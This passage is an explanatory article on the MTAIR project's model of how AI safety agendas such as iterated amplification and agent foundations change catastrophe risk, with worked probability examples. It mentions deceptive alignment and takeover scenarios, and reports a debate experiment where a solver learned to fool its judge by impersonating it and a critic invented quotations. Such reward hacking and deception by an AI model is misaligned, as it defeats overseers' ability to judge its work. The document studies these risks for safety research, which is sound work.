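# The MTAIR model of how AI safety research agendas affect risk

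## How safety research enters the MTAIR model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project is an attempt to map the debate about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence in one diagram. People disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, and whether it will pursue goals its makers never intended. Many of these disputes depend on one another, but the arguments are scattered across books, papers and forum threads. The MTAIR team set out to write down each disputed claim, link it to the claims that bear on it, and eventually attach probabilities, so that readers could enter their own beliefs and see how likely a catastrophe would be if those beliefs were right.

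Part of the diagram concerns research agendas, which are programmes of technical work that aim to make advanced AI safe by a particular route. How much an agenda lowers the risk depends partly on whether the research succeeds, and partly on factors the researchers do not control, such as whether people could have repaired a badly behaved system without the research.

The MTAIR project grew out of a map of hypotheses about AI alignment that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the larger effort. The laboratory paid for the first year, and members from outside it continued with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The team presented its preliminary model in eight posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The contents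 page of *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021), dated 28 July 2021, lists Cottier as the only author of the sixth post, "Modeling the impact of safety agendas". Writing for the team, Cottier warned that this part of the model was much less finished than the others. It loosely covers a few aspects of a few agendas.

### Reading the diagram

The team built the model in Analytica, a visual program for decision models. The model's basic element is the node, which stands for one hypothesis or quantity, such as the year a certain kind of machine first appears. A module is a part of the model with its own nodes and arrows. Most boxes on the top-level diagram are modules that a user can open. Small squares mark the logical relations AND, OR and NOT.

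An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the estimate for the second. Often the first also causes the second, but it does not have to. For example, the model's module on analogies uses the evolution of human intelligence as evidence about how abruptly machine intelligence might improve. Someone who learns that human abilities grew suddenly may raise their estimate of a jump in AI capability, even though human evolution will not cause that jump.

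Chains of arrows show how one dispute affects another. For example, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent, acting to achieve goals, affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it would try and whether it could, which is a separate dispute, both affect the chance of very fast progress, and so the chance of catastrophe. Once every node has a probability or a range, the software can run a Monte Carlo calculation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of outcomes.

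### Three ways to avoid misaligned machines

Safety research enters the model mostly through one node, which the team calls Misaligned HLMI. HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, means machines that, singly or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or can quickly learn to do them. The team preferred the term to "artificial general intelligence", which many readers take to imply a particular theory of what intelligence is. HLMI is misaligned when the technical effort to make it do what people intend has failed.

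People could avoid that outcome in three ways. They might never build HLMI. They might build it and then "correct course as we go", noticing and fixing problems in systems that already exist. Or they might align HLMI ahead of time, so that it behaves as intended from the start. Cottier reports that most people in the AI safety community think alignment ahead of time is necessary, while some in that community and some mainstream AI researchers expect course correction to be enough. The model does not yet include the possibility that humanity coordinates not to build HLMI.

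Misaligned HLMI therefore requires three things to go wrong together, and the rules of probability give its chance as a product:

P(misaligned HLMI) = P(HLMI) × P(course correction fails) × P(not aligned ahead of time)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The second is the chance that course correction fails given that HLMI exists, and the third is the chance that nobody aligned HLMI in advance given that it exists and course correction fails.

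The team published no expert probabilities for these factors, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose HLMI has a 0.9 chance of arriving, course correction then fails with probability 0.6, and alignment ahead of time has a 0.2 chance of success, which leaves a 0.8 chance of failure. The risk is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. If a research agenda raises the chance of alignment ahead of time from 0.2 to 0.3, the risk falls to 0.378, a drop of 5.4 percentage points. For a reader who thinks course correction fails with probability only 0.2, the risk starts at 0.144, and the same research success lowers it by 1.8 points.

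| Illustrative case, with P(HLMI) = 0.9 | Course correction fails | Not aligned ahead of time | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43.2% |
| Better alignment ahead of time | 0.6 | 0.7 | 37.8% |
| Better course correction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36.0% |
| Both improvements | 0.5 | 0.7 | 31.5% |
| Course correction usually works | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14.4% |
| The same, with better alignment ahead of time | 0.2 | 0.7 | 12.6% |

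Two people who agree entirely about how promising an agenda is can therefore differ threefold in how much they value it, because they disagree about the other route. The table also shows that the routes partly substitute for each other. The two improvements are worth 5.4 and 7.2 points separately but only 11.7 together, because both would prevent some of the same disasters.

The conditional wording affects the risk estimate. Suppose that, given HLMI, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. In the easy world, course correction fails 0.3 of the time and alignment ahead of time succeeds 0.35 of the time; in the hard world, the figures are 0.9 and 0.05. The averages are 0.6 and 0.2, as in the first example. But when course correction fails, the world is probably the hard one, where alignment ahead of time is unlikely to succeed. The chance that it succeeds, given that course correction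 fails, is therefore 0.125 instead of 0.2, and the overall risk is about 47% instead of 43%. Anyone who fills in the model by estimating each probability separately will miss this difference.

### Where the agendas connect

The model includes two ways to correct course. People can intervene to fix an HLMI that misbehaves, or AI systems at or near the level of HLMI can make faster progress on safety problems than on new capabilities.

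Intervention is much easier if the system is corrigible, or open to correction by the people responsible for it. HLMI might be corrigible by default or because research made it so, and in either case the team expects operators to be able to deal with dangerous behaviour as it appears. If HLMI is incorrigible, much depends on whether anyone notices the problem. Problems are hard to notice in a system that is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training because this serves a different goal of its own. They are also hard to notice in a system that builds up influence over people as a means to other ends.

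The speed of progress after HLMI also matters. If capabilities grow slowly, operators may have years to catch and repair a fault, but rapid growth could leave them very little time. Rapid growth affects alignment ahead of time less, because that work is finished before the growth begins. To continue the illustration, suppose course correction fails with probability 0.4 if progress is slow and 0.9 if it is fast. Raising the chance of alignment ahead of time by ten percentage points then cuts the risk by 3.6 points in the slow case and 8.1 in the fast one. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has a reason to favour research on alignment ahead of time, even if it is no more likely to succeed.

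The agendas connect to these routes at different places. Iterated amplification feeds into the module on incorrigibility and so supports course correction. In this method, copies of a trained model help a human overseer with harder tasks, and a new model learns to imitate the result. Agent foundations, theoretical work on what reasoning and agency are, feeds into alignment ahead of time, as does work on a "synthesized utility function", which would set out what people value in a form that a machine could pursue. Both also affect whether AI systems could take over the remaining safety work, because someone must first advance the problem far enough for the rest to be automated. Interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, has no route of its own and appears as a few nodes in the module on inner alignment.

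The team had not settled which agendas connect to which routes. Its introduction to the sequence puts outer alignment (choosing a training objective whose best solutions do what the overseer wants) and inner alignment (making the trained system pursue that objective) under alignment ahead of time. But the later post connects iterated amplification, which is mainly a proposal for outer alignment, to corrigibility. In the table, a ten-point improvement in course correction lowers the risk more than the same improvement in alignment ahead of time, so moving an agenda from one route to the other changes its apparent value even if the research stays the same.

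In the model, Misaligned HLMI contributes to scenarios in which one project gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and to others in which humanity gradually loses control to many systems at once. Technical alignment research does little to prevent two other disasters in the model, neither of which requires misalignment. The people who run a leading project could use a perfectly aligned HLMI to do catastrophic harm, or groups with conflicting interests, each with aligned machines, could compete until they had destroyed most of what they cared about.

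### What an agenda has to explain

Cottier found it hard to place most agendas in this structure, and much of the difficulty lay in what their proponents had left unsaid. Four questions run through the post:

- What is the agenda's theory of change, that is, which part of the alignment problem would it solve, and how would that lower the risk?
- What does it assume about how AI will develop?
- How long would the research take, compared with the time until HLMI?
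- What is partial success worth, including any help it gives to other agendas?

The last of these is awkward for a model built largely from true-or-false nodes. A programme might miss its goal and still produce a useful technique, and the team was unsure how researchers thought about such cases or how to represent them.

The post includes an invented agenda, with invented opinions about it, as an example of the kind of answer that would help. The imaginary researcher gives the work a 5% chance of producing a viable alignment procedure within 5 years and a 10% chance within 20. With more resources, the chances rise to 20% and 30%. This researcher evidently thinks the work is limited more by resources than by time, since extra resources quadruple the chance of success within 5 years, while 15 more years without them only double it.

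Figures like these can go straight into the formula. Suppose HLMI is 20 years away, that its builders would use the procedure if they had it, and that the agenda's success is independent of everything else in the example. A 10% chance of success lowers the chance of failing to align HLMI in advance from 0.8 to 0.72, and the total risk from 43.2% to 38.9%. With more resources, the risk would be 30.2%. These results depend heavily on the assumptions that builders would use the procedure and that HLMI is 20 years away.

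Cottier also asked readers to describe the agendas they knew. One researcher who works on "brain-like AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) replied in roughly the format of the invented example. That agenda is useful mainly if human intelligence runs on learning algorithms simple enough to understand, people work out or reinvent those algorithms, and they use them to build HLMI before anyone builds it another way. The researcher thinks the kind of HLMI matters more than when it arrives, because the work would still be relevant if brain-like HLMI came early but mostly useless if a different kind came late. The model compares the date of the research with the date of HLMI, but for this agenda it would first need the probability that HLMI will be brain-like.

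The reply named two acceptable results. One is a design or training plan that lets programmers reliably set the system's motivation, and the other is a demonstration that no such plan exists. The second result would be a reason to discourage brain-like AI and encourage alternatives. It would lower the risk by steering developers away from one kind of HLMI, without aligning any system, so it doesn't obviously fit any of the three routes.

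Cottier then asked whether the attraction was that brain-like AI would be easier to align, or had more to do with relative probabilities, neglect of the area and personal fit. The researcher chose probabilities and neglect, and doubted that safety work should concentrate on futures where safety is easy. This doubt has some merit, because people may manage easy alignment without the extra research, and an agenda is valuable when it changes the result. But research is also more likely to succeed on an easy problem, so this argument is not enough to decide where the effort should go.

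The post names other agendas that the team had not modelled at all. Some were harder to include because little had been written about how they would reduce risk or what success would look like.

### What became of the numbers

The team had always planned to turn the map into a quantitative model by asking experts for probabilities. The last post of the sequence, by Manheim, discusses how to do this and shows why it did not happen quickly. If experts attach different meanings to a term, averaging their answers is not useful. One example is the question of whether "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal) will emerge. Researchers disagree about what counts as one, and those outside the field may never have heard of the idea.

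The team began with a card-sorting exercise borrowed from sociology and anthropology. Participants receive cards bearing terms from AI safety and group them in whatever way seems helpful, explaining their reasons as they do so. They can add cards, or copy one that belongs in two groups, while an interviewer asks why certain terms go together and whether other people would agree. Comparing the results should show where experts understand the field differently, before anyone asks them to estimate probabilities. When Manheim described the method, the team had tried it only internally and had not found a good way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion.

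Even with clear questions, the team would still have had to decide whom to ask. The leading researchers have the least time, and generalist forecasters may be better at prediction even if they know less about the subject. The team also wanted to allow for doubts about the whole exercise, such as the poor record of long-range forecasting or the possibility that the diagram is wrong. Manheim accepted that the conceptual map might be more valuable than any estimates added to it.

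In June 2022 the project summarized its work in a report. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers the same topics as the posts, including the effect of different kinds of safety research. It also describes software that can take in probability estimates, though the estimates themselves would still have to be obtained.

In 2023, members of the project published a working probabilistic model that started from a much simpler argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact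 ways; (5) this power-seeking grows until all of humanity is disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The 2023 model implements a version of this argument in Analytica, where users can enter their own estimates. It represents disagreement among experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty, because two experts may give probabilities of 15% and 80% for the same event.

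Carlsmith's six premises are far easier to fill in than the full MTAIR diagram, but they largely leave out research agendas. Only one premise covers how hard alignment is, and a user who thinks a certain research programme will help can only lower that number by hand. Participants at a workshop on the six-premise model objected to this premise in particular, because alignment could be hard enough that someone builds a misaligned system while more careful developers build aligned ones, which might then help defend against it. They suggested estimating separately the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. The original MTAIR model also leaves out worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned HLMI, as its team acknowledged.

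More recently, Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked claims with a probability for each claim given the claims it depends on. The system first extracts an argument's structure, then adds the probabilities. In the *Preface*, Meyer credits the MTAIR team with showing that formal modelling of such arguments was possible, "even if arduously manual". Meyer reports reducing weeks of that work to minutes, with Carlsmith's argument as the main demonstration, but calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary.

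Carlsmith's argument is a favourable case because he had already numbered its premises. Some safety agendas would be a harder test. Cottier found some of them more difficult to model because less had been written that clearly explained their paths to impact, and a faster way of reading arguments helps only to the extent that the arguments have been written down.

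## Iterated amplification: whether it works in time and whether it is used

Cottier used iterated amplification as the main example in the post on safety agendas because its proponents had published more than most about how it works and what it assumes. The method is meant for tasks that people cannot judge. To train a machine, developers need a way to score its attempts. A program can check who won a board game, and a person can check the label on a photograph. But nobody can reliably tell which of two designs for a transit system will serve a city better, and each real result takes about ten years. Developers may instead use a measure that is easier to collect, such as reported user satisfaction, and a capable system may then learn to manipulate the ratings.

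*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed combining easier judgments to produce ones that people can't make directly. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then helps the person with harder questions.

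One test problem for iterated amplification is small enough to follow by hand. Each of five boxes holds a slip that names the next box to open: 1 leads to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The overseer can look at any slip and wants a model that can find where a long chain of moves ends.

1. At first the model answers at random. The overseer can work out two moves from box 1 alone, by reading the slip in box 1 and then the slip in box 3, which leads to box 5. The model trains on many answers like this until it can give them itself.
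2. For four moves from box 1, the overseer asks the model for two moves from box 1 (box 5), then for two moves from box 5 (box 4). The model trains on these answers until it can jump four moves at once.
3. The overseer joins two four-move answers to get eight moves, and so on. An extra look at one slip takes care of odd numbers.

Each round doubles the model's reach, so five rounds cover every chain of up to 63 moves. The overseer contributes only a way to split questions and combine answers, and nobody gives the model the correct answers to the long questions. In the transit case, combining answers would also involve value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. Christiano and his co-authors hoped a model would learn these along with the facts.

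Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a short program splitting up the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up real problems in this way.

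### The race against HLMI

In the MTAIR model, research on iterated amplification succeeds only if three conditions hold. The research must produce useful results before HLMI arrives, the method must be competitive with less safe methods, and its training objective must be "outer aligned at optimum".

For the first condition, the model compares the year by which the research is good enough with the year of HLMI. The research date depends on investment and on a random term for the unpredictable part of research. Another node, "Extra time", covers the possibility that people recognise a warning that HLMI is near. Safety research might then speed up in the remaining years, through new insight or more money.

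As an illustration, suppose the research takes 10, 20 or 30 years, and HLMI arrives in 15, 25 or 35 years with equal probability.

| Research takes | Probability | Chance of beating HLMI | Chance if a warning saves six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0.4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 years | 0.3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Overall | | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Saving six years has a large effect partly because of the dates chosen for this example. Saving four years would change nothing here, but if the dates were spread smoothly, each year saved would have a small effect. The warning also has to come early enough, and people have to believe it. If the chance that both happen is one half, the overall figure is 0.78.

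Iterated amplification may have less time to work, because recent evidence suggests that AI development has sped up. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Lorica (2026) summarises their findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment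 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubling on well-defined tasks would not necessarily halve the time to HLMI. If it did, HLMI in the example would arrive in 7.5, 12.5 or 17.5 years, and the chance that the safety research succeeds in time would fall from 0.67 to 0.20. If AI also doubled the speed of the research, the chance would return to 0.67. If AI sped up the research by only 50%, the chance would be 0.43.

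So the race depends heavily on whether AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research. It may not, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and iterated amplification is meant to solve the problem of tasks without them. The race in the MTAIR model has nodes for money, chance and warnings, but none for help from AI, which appears only in the part about correcting course after HLMI.

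Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. On that timescale, even the ten-year version of the research would finish too late unless AI shortened it by a similar factor.

### The training objective

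A method is outer aligned at optimum if every model that does as well as possible on the training objective is at least intent-aligned, meaning it tries to do what its overseer wants. The condition is a response to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If only intent-aligned models can get the best possible score, pushing harder towards that score should be less dangerous.

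In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) considers a model that scored perfectly in training under iterated amplification. Such a model would perfectly imitate a person with helpers, so it would behave like a person who can consult other people, who can consult others in turn, without end. Christiano calls this imaginary tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Iterated amplification is outer aligned if HCH is aligned. Hubinger sees reason for hope because people do all the thinking in the tree and developers can control what those people do. But some people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

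Even if the tree is safe, no real model will match it. As Hubinger notes, matching it would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. A real model could differ from the tree in harmful ways, so the tree's safety alone does not make the trained system safe.

### Competitiveness

The remaining condition has three parts, all necessary in the model: training with the method is not prohibitively expensive, the finished system is competitive when it runs, and a team of aligned agents can outperform a single agent and reach any level of capability.

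The three parts of the MTAIR condition closely resemble Hubinger's distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The first part of the MTAIR condition matches training competitiveness, and the other two together roughly make up performance competitiveness.

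Hubinger expects imitation of human language to be competitive for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. That weakness matters less in the MTAIR model because it defines HLMI by information-processing tasks. Running costs may also be manageable, because developers use the tree of questions only for training, and the finished model answers directly.

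Scaling to any capability is a much stronger demand. It is met if people can always break a problem they cannot solve into easier ones, but Hubinger points out that some problems may need flashes of insight that no tree of people could reproduce. Errors can also build up. In the example with the boxes, suppose the model gets 99% of two-move questions right and nothing corrects its mistakes. An answer for 32 moves depends on 16 of those shorter answers, so it would be right only about 85% of the time.

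For illustration, give the three parts probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplied together, they make the method competitive with probability 0.28. If the chance of outer alignment is 0.6, the chance that the whole agenda succeeds is

0.67 × 0.28 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11

or 0.15 with the six extra years. Without the demand for unlimited scaling, the figure of 0.11 would be 0.22, so that one demand halves the chance of success. A method that worked for the first HLMI and failed at some higher level would not meet it, though such a method could still be very useful.

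Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the conditions are independent, which is unlikely, because scaling and outer alignment both depend on how the tree of people behaves. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, scaling has a 0.9 chance and outer alignment 0.8, and in the other the chances are 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the overall chance of success rises from 0.11 to 0.14. If the two outer alignment chances are swapped, because a more powerful tree is harder to keep safe, the overall chance falls to 0.08.

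Christiano and colleagues want to train machines on tasks that people cannot judge, both to specify complex goals better and to let machines perform new tasks. Progress on iterated amplification could therefore bring HLMI closer and leave less time to finish the method.

### Whether developers would use it

The model has no node for whether developers choose to use iterated amplification. It uses the three parts of competitiveness as a proxy, on the reasoning that developers will avoid a safe method if it costs too much or performs badly. But a company may still not use a competitive method if it has already built its systems another way or does not believe the danger is real. If developers adopt a competitive method with probability 0.7, the illustrative chance of success falls from 0.11 to 0.08. The model could also underestimate use, since a law could force companies to use a method they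 would otherwise reject as too expensive.

A deeper objection is that developers may respond to a cheap safety method by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. The group Modeling Cooperation built a web app, SPT Model (short for safety-performance tradeoff), to explore this effect using a model of competition between AI companies by Robert Trager and others. In the model, a company can get a more capable system by accepting a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets each company push performance further to beat its rivals, and the extra risk can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

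Competition makes this worse, but it can happen with a single developer. Suppose that developer chooses a level of capability C, and that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work already done. The developer values a catastrophe at 0, a world without the new system at 1, and a safe world with it at 1 + C. The expected value is then

(1 + C) × e^(−C/S)

which is highest at C = S − 1, as long as S is at least 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and avoids catastrophe with probability 0.61. If other people's research doubles S to 4, the developer chooses C = 3, and the probability falls to 0.47. The safety research has made a catastrophe more likely.

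This argument holds only if the developer was holding back before. If technology or cost limits C to 1, the developer chooses C = 1 in both cases, and doubling the safety work raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.61 to 0.78. Modeling Cooperation similarly finds that once competing companies reach a performance boundary, beyond which gains are prohibitively expensive, a safety improvement always reduces risk. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when companies are reckless enough to be at that boundary already. When they are somewhat cautious, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk, and only the largest improvements are sure to help.

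Whether companies respond to a safety method by taking more risk may change over time. Companies now building systems close to the limit of their abilities have little room to do so. If later systems promise enormous benefits at a serious risk of disaster, companies may hold back, and a cheap safety method could then persuade them to go ahead. The MTAIR model has no arrow for this effect, so a cheaper method can only help in the model.

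### What counts as success

Cottier defines success as a clear and tested procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual HLMI. But the three conditions cover only outer alignment, so inner alignment could still fail. Hubinger therefore pairs iterated amplification with regular inspections, in which a person helped by an earlier version of the model looks for deception in the new one. If inner alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, the illustrative figure of 0.11 drops to about 0.06. Leaving out inner alignment also affects the rest of the MTAIR model, because the success node feeds into the estimate of whether HLMI will be corrigible.

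The model's true-or-false nodes also cannot represent partial success. This is a serious limitation for iterated amplification, because much of the recent evidence comes from related methods that would be useful even without the full scheme. These methods belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, one of the main methods, AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge. Like iterated amplification, debate uses AI to help with questions the judge could not settle alone.

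In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution and rewarded the solver if the solution looked correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the solver wrote a critique before the judge decided, and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

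The solver trained with debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the correct answers. More importantly, the solver trained without a critic later learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers then cannot tell when to stop training.

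The experiment is also relevant to competitiveness. Debate took longer to reach its best accuracy, and it worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution.

People may be better judges than weak AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific topic, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI system argued for one of the answers. The gain from debate is encouraging, but guessing would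 score 50%, and participants started below that because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

These experiments test only one round of help. In iterated amplification, the improved model would become the helper in the next round, so any mistakes the judge missed could carry over.

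The method also assumes that an overseer with helpers does better than the model alone, and researchers can measure whether the help is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI debaters and weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. This is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on such a system.

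## Agent foundations: a disagreement the model could not encode

Agent foundations begins with the question of what it means for a machine to reason and decide well, whereas iterated amplification tries to better supervise the kind of machine learning that companies already use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the version in the MTAIR model under the name "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD). The goal of HRAD, according to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, is an agent architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined.

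Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it reasons about. The agent receives observations through one channel, acts through another, and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real machine meets these conditions. Suppose a computer that runs a building is deciding whether to switch off a fan to save power. If the fan cools the computer's own processor, switching it off could impair the computer's later reasoning. The computer's model of the building therefore has to include the computer itself, though it has too little memory to hold a complete copy of itself.

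Even comparing the two options is difficult. Suppose the computer can prove, by studying its own program, that it will leave the fan on. Then "the computer switches the fan off" is provably false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. The computer can prove that if it switches the fan off, the building will save power, and also that the building will burn down. HRAD researchers want an account of "what would happen if" that still works for an agent that can study itself. They also ask how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove. One method from this research, logical induction, needs an enormous amount of computing power.

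### What the model includes

The MTAIR team modeled HRAD much more simply than iterated amplification. One node covers whether HRAD is possible and another covers how difficult it is. The model then compares the date of success with the date of HLMI.

Suppose HRAD has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, is equally likely to take 10 or 30 years. As in the earlier example, HLMI arrives in 15, 25 or 35 years with equal probability. If HRAD takes 10 years, it always finishes before HLMI arrives. If it takes 30 years, it does so a third of the time. The overall chance of success is therefore one third.

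These nodes leave out whether a finished theory would help anyone build a safe system. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2017 that HRAD had about a 10% chance of helping significantly even if the research reached maturity. Multiplying by that figure lowers the illustrative chance from 33% to about 3%. The model also has no node for whether a design based on HRAD could compete with ordinary machine learning, although it makes competitiveness a condition for iterated amplification.

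Cottier described this part of the model as a substitute for something better. The team had tried to map the debate about the value of HRAD and found that people did not agree about what they were debating. Prompted by this attempt, Issa Rice published an analysis in 2020, describing three versions of the debate and asking which one people were having. The discussion that followed did not settle the question. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, expanded the analysis to four arguments for the work: incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

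### Four cases for HRAD

The most modest case for HRAD is incidental utility, the view that it produces some useful knowledge, whether or not other research would produce more. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures could make an AI system fail. But such work may also speed up AI capabilities, which Dai gave as a reason for stopping his own decision theory research.

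The other cases are more ambitious, because their supporters hold that alignment will fail without HRAD. Several MIRI researchers have argued for deconfusion, comparing building advanced AI today to planning a trip to the Moon before the invention of calculus. The research doesn't have to produce a precise theory, as long as it makes people much less confused about how agents reason. Nate Soares of MIRI pointed out that small early mistakes can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later.

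Rohin Shah, who had worked on the map that preceded MTAIR, expects MIRI's theories to be too imprecise to help build advanced AI. People build complicated things in layers, and they can ignore the lower layers only if those are very reliable. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python does not have to think about circuits. An imprecise theory can still help with something directly above it, as ideas about management can improve a company. But HRAD is at least two steps away from its target, since its theory has to improve machine learning, which then has to produce advanced AI.

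Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that a good safety argument depends on a few very likely assumptions and does not need accurate predictions of everything. For instance, computer security experts don't usually need an exact model of an attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions must hold for the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality can't give much confidence in them. Richard Ngo, another critic, agrees that reducing confusion is valuable but would look for help in cognitive science more than in mathematics and logic.

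Building on Shah's point, Rice defined a precise theory as one that scales to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that scales to at most one. Manheim objected that every extra level loses accuracy, so the important question is whether people can estimate the loss. Economists use a model of perfectly rational buyers and sellers that they know is wrong, because they can begin to estimate its error. They can't do this when they apply more realistic psychology to a whole economy. Rice and Manheim kept the original definition in their paper, but Manheim's objection makes the dispute easier to test. Researchers would have to show how far a theory of rationality could be wrong about a neural network. Shah would be surprised if they could set useful limits on that error, since theories of why neural networks do well on new data mostly fail to set such limits.

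Precise specification is more demanding than deconfusion because it requires a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Its major advantage is that one safe design is enough, so the builders don't have to understand every other possible AI system and can choose whichever design is easiest to understand.

Such a theory may not exist. Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can describe in a short equation. He thinks it is more like evolutionary fitness, which no biologist can calculate from a few simple traits because it depends on an organism's whole body and environment. Demski surprised him by largely agreeing, but argued that a messy subject can still have a useful theory, since biologists benefit from the theory of evolution. Ngo then restated his doubt, saying that even if a good theory of intelligence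 exists, "perfect intelligence" may make no more sense than "perfect fitness". Demski accepted part of this but pointed out that logical induction is about how a limited reasoner improves.

Dewey objected that even a precise theory might be useless in practice. The closest existing work includes AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and he knew of no case where such a description had helped fix or design a real AI system. A theory of this kind might need too much computation, or lose its good properties once engineers approximated it. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare HRAD to the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes, which computer scientists use all the time. These examples are encouraging, but because they are famous successes, they are weak evidence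 of how often basic theory of this kind succeeds.

In the most demanding case, researchers could use the theory to predict roughly what any agent will do, even a neural network that nobody understands. Such a theory would be useful even if companies ignored MIRI's designs, so competitiveness would not be a problem. John Wentworth, who is working towards this goal, compares it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each particle. A commenter on Rice's analysis objected that no method can answer such questions for every possible program, which is a known result in computer science. But that result does not rule out rough predictions about the kinds of agents that people are likely to build.

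### The formula

Rice combined the three ambitious cases into one logical formula. HRAD deserves top priority if

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

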